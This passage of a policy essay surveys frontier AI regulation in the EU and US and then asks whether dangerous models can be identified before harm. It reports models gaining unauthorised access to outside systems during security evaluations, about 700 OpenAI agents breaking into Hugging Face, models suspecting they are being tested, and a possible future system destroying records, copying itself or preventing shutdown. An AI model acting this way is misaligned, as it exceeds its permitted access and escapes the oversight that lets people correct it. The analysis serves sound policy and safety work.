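Raposo does praise the amendment's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which took effect in December 2026. The EU thus added a narrow prohibition in the same law that postponed the broad duties. Those duties could change again before they start. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* notes that the Commission plans to adopt a wider review of the EU's digital rules in early 2027.

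### What California and New York gave up

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024 but failed to become law. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to have a yearly outside audit. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

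Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after many technology companies opposed it. Newsom said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed California's present law, which uses the same compute threshold and has the same weakness. The main difference from the vetoed bill is that developers face no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. This suggests that those duties were a bigger obstacle than the threshold, despite what the veto message said.

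In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

### Colorado's broad law

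Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. It was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them and letting them challenge the result.

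The original duties therefore never applied to anyone. Colorado's experience supports the claim that broad AI laws provoke backlash. But the act was about discrimination, so its replacement is weak evidence about whether a broad law against catastrophe would survive. A legislator might be willing to burden banks and employers to prevent a pandemic, but not to improve how they assess applicants.

### Attempts to override the states

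In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law seven months later.

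Some AI developers would accept national rules if they replaced the states' rules. OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework* in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to adopt requirements from the California, New York and Illinois measures and then override the states. A leading developer's willingness to accept these requirements nationwide suggests that they are a fairly light burden on it.

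Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let Congress override state frontier laws only if the federal law met minimum conditions, and only on the subjects it covered. This caution is reasonable because three state laws are less likely to all be lost than one federal law. If each state law independently had an 80% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be more than 99%, compared with 80% for a single federal law with the same odds. Since the largest developers do business in all three states, even one surviving law would preserve much of the protection.

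Congress has not passed a frontier AI law of its own. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### A licence that no law created

The federal government has regulated frontier models mainly through presidential orders. President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. This was a sensible way to cover small but dangerous biological models, but none of the three state laws has a similar provision.

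Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). It had lasted less than 15 months. The reporting duty was narrow, but it was part of a long order that also covered privacy, civil rights and workers, so revoking the order ended it too.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up voluntary government testing of powerful new models for up to 30 days before their developers share them with other trusted partners. By its own terms, the section on this testing does not authorise a mandatory licence to develop or release AI.

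Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Both models became available again on 1 July.

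At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) used almost the same description in June.

This arrangement lacks most of the safeguards that make reactor licensing tolerable. A company that wants to build a reactor can read the requirements, and the NRC must explain a refusal and may have to defend it in court. The administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but did not publish it, and the test for which models it covers is classified. According to an article in Lawfare, the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, so it is unclear whether it meant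 to restrict that capability or one particular company.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

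The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but warns that a president could use the same power to punish critics or favour companies he had invested in. It recommends that Congress let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

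The arrangement may also miss models that developers keep to themselves, because the June order ties early access to a planned release. This gap is serious because unreleased models caused the break-ins of summer 2026. The America First Policy Institute wants disclosure to cover any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development.

The administration's next step was softer. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, allow independent assessments, and have a board committee review progress.

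Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that still leaves questions open. The commitment adds outside assessment and board review to what several companies already did. But a company under commercial pressure could drop these promises more easily than it could break a state law.

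### Whether narrow rules last longer

This history does not necessarily show that narrow AI rules outlast broad ones, though it may appear to. The table lists the eight main rules and excludes voluntary promises and the unpublished federal framework.

| Rule | Reach | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Broad | Postponed by 12 to 16 months before they started |
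| Colorado's 2024 act | Broad | Postponed, then replaced before it started |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Narrow | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Biden's reporting duty | Narrow | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Narrow | Vetoed |
| California's 2025 law | Narrow | In force |
| New York's law | Narrow | Weakened after the legislature first passed it |
| Illinois's law | Narrow | Enacted in July 2026 and still intact |

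Both broad rules failed or changed, but so did three of the six narrow ones. If breadth made no difference and chance alone decided which five of the eight rules failed or changed, both broad rules would be among the five 36% of the time. The evidence that breadth matters is even weaker than that figure suggests, because Illinois and New York copied California, so their laws are hardly separate cases.

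Whether a rule lasts may depend more on how much it demands than on how much it covers. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's law would have barred the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, but neither provision became a lasting part of state law. The state laws that survived let developers set their own safety thresholds. In the simple model's terms, a narrow rule may be more likely to last (a high *r*) partly because it removes little of the risk (a low *s*).

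The EU's chapter on general-purpose models is a partial exception. It carries large fines and lets the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and so far it has survived with few changes. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and nobody knows how member states would react if it used them against a popular model.

Broad rules have also struggled because they take more preparation. The EU's high-risk rules needed technical standards, testing organisations and authorities in 27 countries before they could work, while a single office in Brussels can supervise the few developers whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A postponement for lack of preparation isn't necessarily a sign of backlash, but it leaves people just as unprotected.

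Older laws also count against the simple conclusion. Europe's broad crop law lasted 36 years before the EU adopted its reform, and the Delaney Clause still covers food additives 68 years after it was passed. Both were in effect before the most serious attempts to narrow them began. The two broad AI laws lost support before companies had to comply, when businesses could still hope to avoid the cost. If rules are most vulnerable during that period, the EU's high-risk duties will be in danger until at least December 2027, but could last once companies have paid to meet them.

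Generally worded laws can also remain applicable for a long time. A class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which dates from 1987. If the claim succeeds, a law written for human hackers will cover AI agents without an amendment.

### Models from abroad

Neither kind of rule does much about a capable model that a foreign developer publishes for anyone to download. Freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their case for resilience.

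This limits what a domestic licence can achieve. If a US agency held back a dangerous model for a year, people could probably download a similarly capable one from abroad well before the year ended, unless slowing the leading companies also slowed the developers who follow them. The delay would still give governments time to build defences.

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and it covers even free models if they were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could fine such a developer but would struggle to collect from a company with no office or customers in Europe.

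Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The First Amendment is one possible obstacle. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, and a developer might argue that it protects model weights too.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their weights once they publish them. Advanced chips are one plausible chokepoint, since a foreign developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. A government could also regulate domestic cloud companies that run downloaded models for customers. This would make it harder to run thousands of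 copies at once, but it would not stop an attacker who needed only one copy and owned the hardware to run it.

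## Whether dangerous AI can be identified before it does harm

Regulators need evidence about AI models to decide which ones a specific rule should cover or, under a general regime, when to grant permission. They can look at how much computing power a developer used to train a model, how the model performs in tests, and the developer's arguments about its safety.

### What training compute still shows

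Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that pace, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using an eighth of the compute, well below the state laws' threshold.

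The relationship between training compute and capability now appears to be changing faster. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's unreleased results between August and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, but they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If they are right, each increase in compute now brings a larger gain in capability than it used to.

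Developers also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, as OpenAI did with o1, or by running many copies together. Training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy or a thousand. A law could also count the compute used to run models, but most of that compute is used for harmless work such as drafting emails.

Compute is still a good way to decide which companies must answer a regulator's questions, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is safe.

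### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but a high score on a written test doesn't show what people can do with a model's help. Frontier models already outperform experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised laboratory trial that tested whether this ability helps beginners in practice.

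Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without *safety classifiers*, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

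| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the people with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

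These results are reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. But so few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by simplifying some of it and not requiring participants to obtain their own materials. But a trained biologist might have got more help from the same models, because an expert can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

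The trial was also slow compared with AI development. It began in June 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A regulator that required a trial like this before every release would delay each model by about eight months.

Anthropic's classifications of its own later models are more worrying. The company sets a lower threshold for models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in capability. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted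 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in trials of biological assistance and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

These judgements don't contradict the trial, which tested older models with beginners. A company can also sensibly treat a model as dangerous without proving that it is, but a regulator who had to prove danger in court could not.

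Reaching a capability threshold is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards, and somebody has to check that they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic did not notice at the time. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of that risk, though to no higher than "low". In the company's report, Anthropic also changed its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A legal capability threshold would need a definition that companies could not change by themselves.

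### Why a clean test proves little

Testers also want to know what a model will do when nobody has asked it to do harm, and the worst behaviour may be rare. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

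At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If the model had misbehaved only once in 1,000 runs, 43 runs would have had about a 4% chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. A model just below that rate could still misbehave almost 1,000 times in a million tasks.

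This calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. But models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

Tests can also become too easy. Once models complete nearly every task, testers can't tell a slightly better model from a much better one. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have reached this point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

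### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's argument

Because no single test is enough, developers combine their evidence into a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. It argues, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in its previous report.

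Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

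This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing will also stop applying once the models become capable enough.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. In a March review of whether the same model might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) also took some confidence from weeks of public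 use without a major incident. An agency deciding whether to allow a release would not have a record of public use.

By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. The public can't easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That concern is fair if fast progress is itself dangerous, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

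Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can check their conclusions (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She says there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that an AI system might try to undermine human control. A regulator could use legal powers to see redacted evidence, but it would still have no reliable way to measure that risk.

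### The stage at which a rule has to apply

A rule that applied only to public releases would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company over six days during an evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

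Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents during testing, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

| Date | Model | Stage | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Security evaluation | Unauthorised access to outside systems, which Anthropic discovered in August |
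| Disclosed 30 July 2026 | Claude models, in three incidents | Security evaluations | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| July 2026 | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI prototype | Security evaluation | Break-in at Hugging Face, followed by a compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI security evaluation | Effects on real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, though AISI says no harm resulted |

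Testing can itself be dangerous. Testers want to see everything a model can do, so they often switch off its safeguards and give it realistic tools. A law that required more tests without setting conditions for running them safely could cause more accidents.

Different dangers require rules at different stages. A regulator has to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Rules against misuse by customers need not apply until release, but rules against accidents and loss of control have to apply when a company first runs a model internally, especially if the model can reach outside computers.

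The three state frontier laws partly do this by covering internal use, although they might not require a developer to report a break-in that injured nobody. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, also complained that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for compliance had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Why self-improvement is hard to define in law

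Amodei's proposed speed limit would require developers to wait before using a new model to improve its successors. Officials would have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement to enforce it. Suppose Northgate, the imaginary company with a large chatbot, has to wait 60 days. During that time, one engineer uses the new chatbot to fix a bug in the company's training software, another uses it to write practice questions for the next model, and a manager uses it to plan a purchase of chips. All three are helping to build the next model. A definition that covered all these uses would ban most useful work with the chatbot inside the company. If the definition covered only research without human involvement, Northgate could comply by having an employee click "approve".

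The law could limit how much AI speeds up research, but nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR thought the company's overall progress on well-specified tasks had only about doubled, because faster engineers still have to wait for training runs and many of their experiments fail. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI but called that a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

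Even the overall pace is hard to measure. Brinsa reports that METR's estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on its assumptions about task difficulty. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, the same company could be well under or well over it. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but wrote in the private version of its report that it was "plausible" that AI had more than doubled it.

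A better rule might start a waiting period at an event that officials can verify, such as the day staff other than testers first get access to a new model. Nobody working on the next model could use the new one until the period ended. This would be overbroad, since it would stop an engineer from using the model to fix a harmless bug. But it would avoid an argument over whether the fix counted as self-improvement, and officials could use access records to check whether the company had obeyed.

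### Learning from accidents or acting before them

Supporters of waiting can point out that the incidents of 2026 taught developers a lot without causing a catastrophe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October, it could resume most of its work. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. These were practical fixes for known problems, and legislators might not have thought of them in advance.

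The law has changed less. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), but Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge during development, but says the institute is trying to improve best practice and "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

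Companies can learn from an accident only if they notice it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed another set of transcripts, which contained the incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In the attack on Hugging Face, people first thought that one or two agents were involved, but there were 700.

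They must also agree on the cause. One of Calvin's complaints was about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that some incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation and had connected them to the internet by mistake. But AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately. AISI found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Better computer security might prevent a similar accident without fixing whatever made the model behave that way.

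Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, like the engineers who studied Three Mile Island, still had evidence to examine. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the company's agents had done (METR, 2026). A more capable system might destroy the records, copy itself to other computers or prevent people from shutting it down. If it succeeded, people might be unable to investigate or correct the mistake. A pandemic started with a model's help might also kill millions before anyone could change the rules.

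Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, fears that AI which improves itself could make progress uncontrollable within a couple of years (Benton, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). This is a forecast, and none of the known incidents came close to such an outcome. But METR's reviewers gave limited capability as their main reason for thinking the risk was low, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about much stronger models. It makes sense for governments to wait for evidence of failures that people can survive and study, but they can only prevent the others by acting on incomplete evidence.

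### If the tests stay weak

A general precautionary regime would come close to banning frontier AI if regulators strictly enforced the burden of proof. Supporters would have to either defend an indefinite halt for the most dangerous systems or accept a lower standard of proof. The lower standard would leave the public with the cost of licensing but little protection.

Officials could still use frontier rules to decide which companies to watch, but the rules should not depend on a model failing a test. Every large developer would need to secure its model weights, isolate risky experiments and monitor its agents, whatever the test results. Amodei's plan is more vulnerable to tests that miss dangerous capabilities, because an agency could not block a model if it did not know the model had reached the capability threshold.

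The approach of regulating uses and building resilience depends least on testing models, because a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used. But it would not make companies' internal experiments any less dangerous.

A general duty would cover hazards that testers had not thought to look for, but it would be hard to enforce because a company could say it had run the best tests available and found nothing. A court could more easily judge whether the company had kept complete records, investigated warning signs and let outsiders inspect its work, so a legislature should write out those obligations in full.
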